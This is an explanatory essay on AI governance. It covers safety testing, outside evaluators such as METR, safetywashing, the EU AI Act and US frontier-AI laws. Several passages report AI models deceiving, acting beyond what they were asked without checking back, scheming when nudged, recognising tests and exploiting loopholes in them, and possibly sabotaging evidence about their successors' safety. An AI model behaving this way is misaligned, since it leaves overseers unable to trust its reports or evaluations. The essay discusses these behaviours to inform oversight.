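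### A test that stopped a release

In the clearest recent case of a test changing a company's decision, OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model also tended to do more than it was asked without checking back.

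In this case the tests had found a tendency to deceive, which needs a different remedy from a dangerous ability. A company can leave a model's knowledge of biology intact and filter dangerous requests. Deception is much harder to filter out, because the people who need protection rely on the model's reports about its own work. The developer usually has to retrain the model or, as in this case, withhold it.

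The decision deserves to be taken seriously because OpenAI held back a model it had described as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science, among other fields, and had meant for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. But the standard was OpenAI's own, and outsiders couldn't tell how far Astra fell short of it or whether another company would have released the same model. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*.

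A company that keeps a model from customers must also decide whether employees may use it. Anthropic's policy treats sabotage by AI systems as most plausible in the near term inside the big AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence about their safety. Jain similarly said of Astra that development had to be safe within the company as well as after release.

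### What a passed test leaves open

A test can show that a model has an ability or tendency more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what developers or users want. In December 2024 it evaluated six leading models and found that several could scheme when researchers strongly nudged them towards a goal, according to its overview, *Scheming research*. If all six had behaved well, the test would not have shown that they were unable to scheme, because a different nudge might have led them to do so.

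Sample size is part of the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 300 test scenarios. If its true rate of misbehaviour were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%. For a model that carries out a million tasks a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures daily.

Even this calculation assumes that the test scenarios resemble real use and that the model treats the two alike. Bengio and colleagues found that the second assumption had weakened by early 2026. It had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

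Suppose one model misbehaves in 40% of test scenarios and its successor in only 4%, but remarks about possibly being in a test appear much more often in the successor's output. The drop in misbehavior would then be hard to interpret.

A model could consider the possibility of a test every time and still not behave any better because of it. Still, the fall from 40% to 4% could reflect a better-behaved model, a model better at recognising tests, or some of each, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

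In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage. There are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra therefore worries that people are discussing how to audit safety claims before companies make any claims precise enough to audit.

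### How outside evaluators get in

A developer that writes its own tests, sets its own thresholds and grades its own results has good reason to invite outside reviewers. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. At first, outsiders mostly tested the model itself, but they have since gained access to information from inside the company. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it also received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

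For an assessment in early 2026, several companies went further and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models produce before answering. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. The assessment covered whole companies and was not tied to a product launch, so it could include models that no customer had seen.

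In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions.

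OpenAI is giving outside evaluators a larger role too, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), but many doubts remain about how mature their science is and how independent they are.

METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which shows how a developer's right to redact works in practice, concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI is a hazard because it could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for this hazard is for AI progress to reach double its expected rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The threshold has proved hard to define. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if the company estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

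Anthropic reported publicly in August that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. In the private version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions.

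METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The estimate was so uncertain and so close to the threshold that Anthropic could defensibly have said the models had crossed it or that they had not, and it chose the answer that suited it better.

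Readers cannot easily judge METR's findings for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. The right to disclose this matters because outsiders would otherwise not know how much of the case was missing.

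Outside evaluators also have no general right to take part. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's redactions prevent readers from assessing its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its leadership, board or trust decides whether the redactions are that serious. The trust can also request a review, and Anthropic has invited reviews that its policy didn't require, including METR's.

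### Safetywashing

Critics use the word "safetywashing" for work that makes a company or a model look safer without reducing the danger, by analogy with the "ethics washing" described in the previous section. Ren, Basart and colleagues gave the word a technical meaning in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a developer can present an ordinary product improvement as progress on safety.

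A broader form of the charge concerns the evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges finds this comparison so misleading that it resembles an attempt to avoid real oversight.

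Funding raises a similar doubt, because Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. There are also no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

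Anthropic replies that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify and don't reduce it. For formal reviews of its Risk Reports, its policy excludes organisations with a financial stake in the company and reviewers who are related to, romantically involved with or living with someone there. Under the policy, reviewers also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation.

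The November reviews are evidence against the strongest version of the charge. Seven weeks after Gyges published the essay, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether a threshold had been crossed and reported how much evidence the company had removed. An organisation that existed to provide cover would hardly have done that. But the reviews do not answer the complaint about authority. A bank supervisor acts for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR can only publish. OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that a company may act on a bad result, but no outsider could have made it do so.

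### Whose risk a threshold accepts

Anthropic wants developers to argue that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but even with better tests and freer evaluators, no experiment can determine what counts as significant. Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by 1 in 10,000, and that such a pandemic would kill ten million people. The model then causes 1,000 expected deaths a year. It also helps researchers find drugs sooner, which benefits patients. Testing might, with luck, narrow the estimate of the added chance of a pandemic, but it cannot determine whether the trade is acceptable, or whether the people who would die must have some say in it.

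The same difficulty arose with fairness metrics, where the arithmetic showed that somebody had to choose but not who should choose or how. In a safety framework the choice is easier to overlook because the threshold looks like a technical quantity. The threshold also determines which harms count at all. Anthropic reserves its framework for catastrophes and handles other harms through its usage policy and separate research, so a model that makes a thousand small frauds easier crosses no threshold in the framework. Caution also burdens some people more than others, for instance a biologist whose legitimate question a filter blocks and who has no institution to vouch for an exemption.

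At present a company's chief executive and one other officer weigh these interests for people who are mostly neither its customers nor its neighbours. Anthropic writes in its policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. It expects this may partly take the form of national regulation.

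## How regulation turns concerns into duties

Ethics staff can recommend a change and METR can publish a disagreement, but neither can oblige a company to respond. A legislature can, in several steps. It specifies who must act and which risk the rule covers. It sets a duty, usually in general terms, and leaves the technical detail to standards or codes that specialists write later. It requires companies to produce evidence that they have met the duty, and it empowers an authority to inspect that evidence and punish failures. The EU completed the early steps for its AI Act, the most ambitious AI law so far, by 2024, but the standards and the authorities were late.

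### The steps in the AI Act

For the applicant-ranking software from earlier sections, the Act places duties on the provider, which develops the software or sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, in this case the employer that uses it. The Act classifies AI systems by intended use and lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the software is high-risk whatever its test results. A frontier safety framework instead bases the protections a model needs on its measured abilities.

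The provider must run a risk management system, examine its data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) traces the risk management duty to product safety. The provider identifies risks, applies controls and decides what residual risk is acceptable.

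The EU AI Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for "appropriate". European standards bodies write harmonised standards that are supposed to make such words concrete, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the law. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton", because binding duties and large fines form a hard shell around content that others still have to specify.

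Before selling the software, the provider must show that it meets the requirements. For recruitment tools, the provider does this assessment itself. Kaminski and Selbst point out that outside assessors check AI with implications for physical safety, whereas providers mostly self-certify AI that threatens fundamental rights. The employer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, but an ordinary private employer does not have to.

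National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that removes unsafe products from sale, enforce these duties. They can demand documents and order a system off the market. A provider that breaches the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Part of the Act | Example | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring | Do not sell or use | February 2, 2025 |
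| General-purpose AI models | The model behind a chatbot | Document the model; for models with systemic risk, also evaluate it and reduce the risks | August 2, 2025 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output | August 2, 2026 |
| New prohibition on sexual material | "Nudification" apps | Do not sell or use | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | Recruitment, education, credit, law enforcement | The full set of duties above | December 2, 2027 |
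| High-risk systems inside products | Medical devices, machinery | The same | August 2, 2028 |

Unlike the rest of the Act, the rules for general-purpose models attach duties to the model itself, because such a model has no single intended use. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A Code of Practice details these duties, as standards are supposed to do for high-risk systems.

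### The Digital Omnibus

The two high-risk dates in the table were originally August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in the standards and in national arrangements for governing and assessing AI systems. Without it, companies would have had to prove that they met requirements that were not yet fully specified, sometimes to authorities that their governments had not yet set up.

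The postponement is sensible on those grounds, but it also means that applicants rejected by biased software in 2027 will mostly lack the Act's protections. The Omnibus also permanently reduces some duties. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support this understanding. AI inside a product counts as a "safety component" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes features meant only for convenience or efficiency.

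The National Law Review rightly warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause. The transparency duties still applied from August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment gave the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. It also gave more companies a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when they need it to find and correct bias.

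The new prohibition added by the Omnibus draws on ethics, safety research and law. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union justifies it in ethical terms, describing non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, in particular against women. A system is prohibited if its provider intends it to produce such material, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators' examples of safeguards include refusal training, output filters and abuse detection, which are all standard tools of safety work. Providers must keep their safeguards in line with the state of the art, so the legal duty becomes more demanding as safety research improves.

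### Product safety and fundamental rights

The EU's AI Act takes its regulatory methods from product-safety laws, such as those for lifts and toys, partly for constitutional reasons. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it power, and they have given it broad power over the internal market but no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The EU therefore wrote the Act as a law about which products may be sold, although much of its purpose is to protect people from biased or intrusive algorithms.

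Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that product-safety law and fundamental-rights law are built differently, and that a law which joins them without allowing for this may not work. In an earlier version of the article, they compared the Act to a medley, which is meant to combine the best of two repertoires but may end up with too little of either.

Product rules set out in advance what a maker must do, and an inspector can usually measure whether the maker did it, whereas the content of a right emerges afterwards, from disputes about what happened to particular people. "Thinking in human rights is always thinking in cases", according to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act*. A regulator might reasonably accept a lift brake that fails once in a hundred million trips. But an applicant whom software marks down because she is a woman suffers discrimination, however rarely this happens.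 Kaminski and Selbst similarly observe that relying on product recalls means accepting some harm along the way, but EU courts normally ask whether a right was violated at all.

Almada and Petit build their argument on three ideas from research on law and technology. One is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law. This happened while the Act was being written, when legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that sorted systems by purpose. Another is the regulatory lens, which roughly means that the legal category people choose for a technology affects which of its problems they notice. For example, people who see the ranking software as a product may notice its defects. Kaminski and Selbst would prefer to see it as part of a bureaucracy, making decisions that people should be able to contest.

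Institutional path dependence is the tendency of organisations to keep using the methods they know. Kaminski and Selbst fear that officials with a background in product safety will enforce the Act by that field's values. By late 2024, countries had announced widely varying plans for enforcing it. Finland's draft relied on ten existing market surveillance authorities, with its transport and communications agency as the point of contact. Italy proposed its cybersecurity agency, while Luxembourg and Malta turned to their data protection authorities. Officials with very different training could therefore judge the same recruitment tool in different countries.

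The best defence of the Act is that it was meant to protect rights together with other laws. Graef and Nemitz describe it this way in *Addressing the Challenge of Protecting Fundamental Rights Through AI Regulation*. Both worked for the European Commission, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The rejected applicant is still protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, data protection law and the laws against sex discrimination. Kaminski and Selbst accept that these laws partly justify the product-safety approach. The Act could also help applicants use these laws, since an applicant with a good legal claim often has no evidence, and the Act makes the provider and employer create logs and documents that might supply it.

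Other defenders find more protection of rights in the Act. Pavlidis argues that fundamental rights are more than aspirations there, because they serve as legal thresholds and procedural triggers throughout a system's life. Gill-Pedro sees the fundamental rights impact assessment as a tool for governments. On his reading, a public authority that decides against using AI, or assesses its effects more thoroughly than the Act requires, acts outside the scope of EU law, so a disappointed supplier cannot use internal market rules to challenge the decision. Bryson (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, calls the Act a "rock-solid piece of legislation", but she advised on it from its earliest stages.

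The defence is weaker on remedies. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions and lets them complain to a market surveillance authority, but it gives them no right to sue the provider or the authority. Under the EU's data protection law they can sue both, and many questions about data rights reached the EU's highest court through such lawsuits. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in February 2025.

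Regulators also have little experience to draw on. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the management of risks to fundamental rights as immature compared with that of risks to health and safety. Yet *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* observes that the CE mark, which manufacturers put on a toy to declare that it meets EU rules, could now also indicate respect for rights. Almada and Petit's warning is conditional, and nobody can test it properly until the high-risk duties apply.

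### From ethical requirements to the Act

Parts of the Act go back to the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. The group set out seven requirements, most of which reappear in recognisable form among the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

| Requirement in 2019 | What became of it in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
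| Technical robustness and safety | Duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Duties on data quality; privacy stays mainly with data protection law |
| Transparency | Logs, instructions for deployers, and notices for people who meet a chatbot or deepfake |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Providers must examine their data for bias; consulting affected people is mostly voluntary |
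| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes; makers of general-purpose models must document energy use |
| Accountability | Documentation, quality management and penalties; redress mostly comes from other laws |

A company that ignored the guidelines faced no penalty. Writing the requirements into law made them enforceable but also narrower. The expert group wrote for all AI systems, while the binding versions apply mainly to high-risk ones. The parts that became duties were those a provider can carry out on its own product and document. The biggest losses concerned effects on society, the environment and people's chances of redress, which are harder to examine in that way.

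Mantelero (2025) sees a more serious loss in legislators' move away from a broader approach that would have asked whether a community finds an AI system acceptable in light of its values. He also criticises the Act for relying mainly on risk and lacking a central set of principles made for AI. Kaminski and Selbst similarly argue that risk regulation tends to assume that a technology "must be fixed so that it can be used". The ethics staff in the second section sometimes concluded that a product should not use AI at all, but a provider can satisfy the high-risk duties without considering that option.

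The prohibitions are the exception, because legislators did decide that some uses should not be allowed. Kaminski and Selbst trace almost all the original prohibitions to news stories about particular applications. Journalists and researchers who documented a specific harm seem to have obtained a clearer rule from legislators than the experts who wrote general principles did.

### From company frameworks to state law

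Safety frameworks became law more directly in the United States. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, which thresholds they use and how they protect their models from theft. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to the online guide *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*.

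Large developers already did much of this voluntarily. SB 53 made it compulsory, prohibited false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protected employees who report dangers. A company can no longer drop its framework when a competitor pulls ahead, but it can still loosen the framework because it sets the thresholds. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This rule makes public, but does not forbid, changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry (described in the previous section).

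SB 53 also kept the narrow scope of the frameworks. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if it involves certain kinds of event, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Software that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not meet this definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison that found no direct counterpart in EU law for "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", the California term for an event that a developer must report. A developer that serves both markets therefore has to work with two sets of definitions of harm.

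Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Illinois legislators have also passed a bill on frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

California requires a company to disclose its own judgement, while the EU writes the duties into law but has struggled to specify them. Both go further than most governments. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 countries with no frontier developer, and found that only 22% of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions required developers to evaluate their models. Many had bodies that could test models, but almost none of these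 bodies had the power to act on the results.

### Federal law and the White House Accord

The future of the state laws depends partly on Congress, which can pre-empt, or override, them with a federal statute. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove that part. They argued that it would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

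The two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require larger developers to publish risk management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to the summary on Capitol Releases. It would also set a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, the subject of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Supporters of pre-emption want to spare developers from having to follow different rules in different states, but states would lose the power to correct a federal standard that proved weak or badly enforced. The audits would be an improvement on SB 53, which doesn't require any. But ARI, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

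No such pre-emption was in force in early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but think a federal standard could follow.

The White House relies on voluntary commitments, which leading AI companies made in September 2026 when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. California can fine a developer that ignores its own published framework, but a company does not break the law by going back on a voluntary commitment.

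### Which risks US federal documents cover

If lawmakers listened mainly to safety researchers, federal documents would probably neglect the concerns of ethicists, and vice versa. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check. The team, mostly from MIT, examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance. A language model scored each document on 24 risks: 1 if the document did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3, or "good coverage", if it clearly described measures against the risk, typically in at least a paragraph.

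The table shows some of the results. Hung and colleagues did not sort the risks by field, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with good coverage | Field that mainly studies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | Safety |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 | Safety |
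| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | Ethics |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 | Both |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | Safety |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | Ethics |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | Safety |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 | Ethics |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 | Ethics |
| Several AI systems interacting harmfully | 9 | 1% | 1 | Safety |

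Each field has well-covered and neglected topics. AI that pursues its own goals, a central worry of safety researchers, appears as often as environmental harm. Discrimination appears much less often than security weaknesses, but documents that mention it are more likely to contain a specific proposal (37 of 87, compared with 73 of 332 for security weaknesses). According to Hung and colleagues, lawmakers tend to write about risks that fit an established category of regulation, such as privacy or computer security. They write little about harms that are indirect, cumulative or technically difficult, or for which nobody is clearly responsible. This explains the pattern better than the divide between the fields does.

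The counts don't measure how well the law protects people. The 684 documents include bills that never passed, and a minor provision counts as much as a major executive order. Even a measure described in detail may never be carried out. The classification is also approximate. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that maintains the collection, says researchers chose the language model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to record coverage where a document merely uses governance language, which suggests that even some of the low counts may be too high.

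The study also leaves out state laws, and the collection behind it excludes most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, only 93 of the documents mention finance, although experts in a related survey rated the sector extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. But American lenders have had to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act since 1974, and it prohibits discrimination whether a clerk or an algorithm makes the decision. Employers face similar laws when they use software to rank applicants. The figure of 87 documents therefore understates how much federal law addresses discrimination. It is harder to name an older statute written for anything like an AI system that pursues its own goals, although people harmed by one might still sue for negligence. If general laws were included, the safety topics at the bottom of the table might look more neglected than discrimination.

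## The EU Code of Practice: which risks count and how they are tested

The EU's AI Act tells the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". CSET points out that it is unclear what this means in practice. A company could take the phrase to cover engineered pandemics, biased recruitment software or both. The EU commissioned the Code of Practice to clarify the requirement, and the drafters had to choose among concerns that safety researchers and ethicists had mostly pursued separately.

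### How the Code was written and what a signature does

The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting of the code on September 30, 2024, with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Companies, academics, civil-society groups and governments could comment, but thirteen independent experts wrote the text. The AI Office had chosen them to lead four working groups, partly because they had no financial interests at stake. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

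The experts published drafts on November 14 and December 19, 2024, and on March 11, 2025. They received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act set a deadline of May 2, 2025 for the final version, which came out on July 10.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets those duties, while a company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, has to do so by other adequate means. Signing makes compliance more predictable but doesn't guarantee it. Since the first draft, the text has stated that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

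The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines up to the same maximum as for breaches of the high-risk rules. When setting a fine, it must consider any commitments the company made under a code of practice. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2, 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

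Signatories of the safety chapter follow much the same routine as companies with a frontier safety framework, and they still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. But the Code lists some risks that they must include, and most of the dispute was about that list.

### The list of risks, draft by draft

| Version | Risks every signatory must treat as systemic | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may add more, such as major accidents or large-scale privacy violations |
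| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories must consider a second list, which includes privacy, surveillance and sexual abuse imagery |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional list, now including discrimination |
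| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic |

The first draft, which left many questions open, put discrimination on the same list of risks as weapons and cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept discrimination on the list but narrowed it to a model's own tendency to discriminate, for example when many companies use the model for important automated decisions, and excluded deliberate misuse. It also moved automated AI research into the entry on human oversight, because a model that speeds up such research could lead to unpredictable new models.

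The third draft moved discrimination from the mandatory risks to the optional ones. The digital-rights organisation CDT explains the practical consequences in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). A company had to define levels of severity for each mandatory risk, including one it would not accept, but had to do so for an optional risk only if it selected that risk. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the company had selected, so they had no duty to check whether it had left one out.

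The final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), is a compromise. Considering rights is no longer optional for signatories when they look for systemic risks. But they must always assess the four named risks in full, whereas they can drop discrimination if they conclude that their model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

### Whether discrimination is a systemic risk

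The chairs defended the third draft on legal and practical grounds. They took the Act to mean that a systemic risk must result from the special abilities of the most advanced models, whereas much older software can also discriminate. They also argued that harms to rights arise mostly when another company builds a product on the model, in a setting the model's developer doesn't control. CDT quotes them as writing that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

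In March 2025, several of the Act's negotiators wrote to the Commission to object that they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to rights voluntary. The signatories included members of the European Parliament from rival parties and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states as a Spanish minister. They argued that once a model falls into the systemic-risk class, its developer must assess every kind of harm named in the definition. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a 2025 letter from the 5Rights Foundation, ARTICLE 19, Avaaz and others, supported them.

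Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it can spread at scale across the value chain, the series of companies that build on one another's products.

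Fundamental rights therefore have the same status as safety, and nobody could exclude them as a category. But the negotiators' argument also has a weakness, because the words "specific to" would have no effect if every harm to rights from a model in this class counted.

Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, supports the critics because it includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risks, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles. If a risk counted only when simpler software could not cause it, discrimination would almost never qualify and including it as an example would be pointless. Harmful manipulation would also have trouble qualifying, since propagandists have manipulated people without AI, yet the chairs kept it on the mandatory list.

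The drafters' second draft is also evidence against their position. It included discrimination in its list of risks, even though specificity to high-impact capabilities was one of the considerations behind that list. The Act did not change between that draft in December and the third draft in March.

There is also some evidence that discrimination can grow with capability. CDT cites research on African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but were also more prejudiced against it. One line of research can't establish a general rule, but it suggests that developers should test whether their models' abilities make discrimination worse. They would have no reason to do so if the definition excluded that possibility.

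The argument about downstream uses is stronger. Suppose a supplier uses a general-purpose model to build the applicant-ranking software described in earlier sections. The model's developer doesn't know the job, the applicants or the cut-off for an interview, all of which affect the fairness metrics. The employer therefore could not predict from the developer's laboratory bias score how many qualified women the finished product will reject.

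Still, criminals who misuse a model also act downstream, and the Code requires developers to assess what the model would enable them to do. If a model rates the same CV lower under a woman's name, every product built on it may do the same. This fits well with the third part of the definition, which covers risks that spread across the value chain. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards without certifying each vehicle model.

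CDT also examined the laws that were supposed to cover the gap. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply only if the finished product falls into a high-risk class, and even then the supplier must address only risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information. It may be unable to fix bias in a model it bought, and the third draft did not require the model's developer to tell the supplier how it had checked its training data for bias. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, does not require any assessment of fundamental rights.

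CDT's argument is persuasive. The employer remains liable under discrimination law, so the applicant has some protection. But the company best placed to find the bias had no clear duty to look for it, and the supplier that had the duty often lacked the information. Coordination fails here both in exchanging evidence and in naming a responsible party.

The second draft had hinted at a better solution by recognising that a model's developer might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it. The developer could be required to test for bias and pass the results to customers. It would then report what only it can measure, while the product's supplier would remain responsible for the product.

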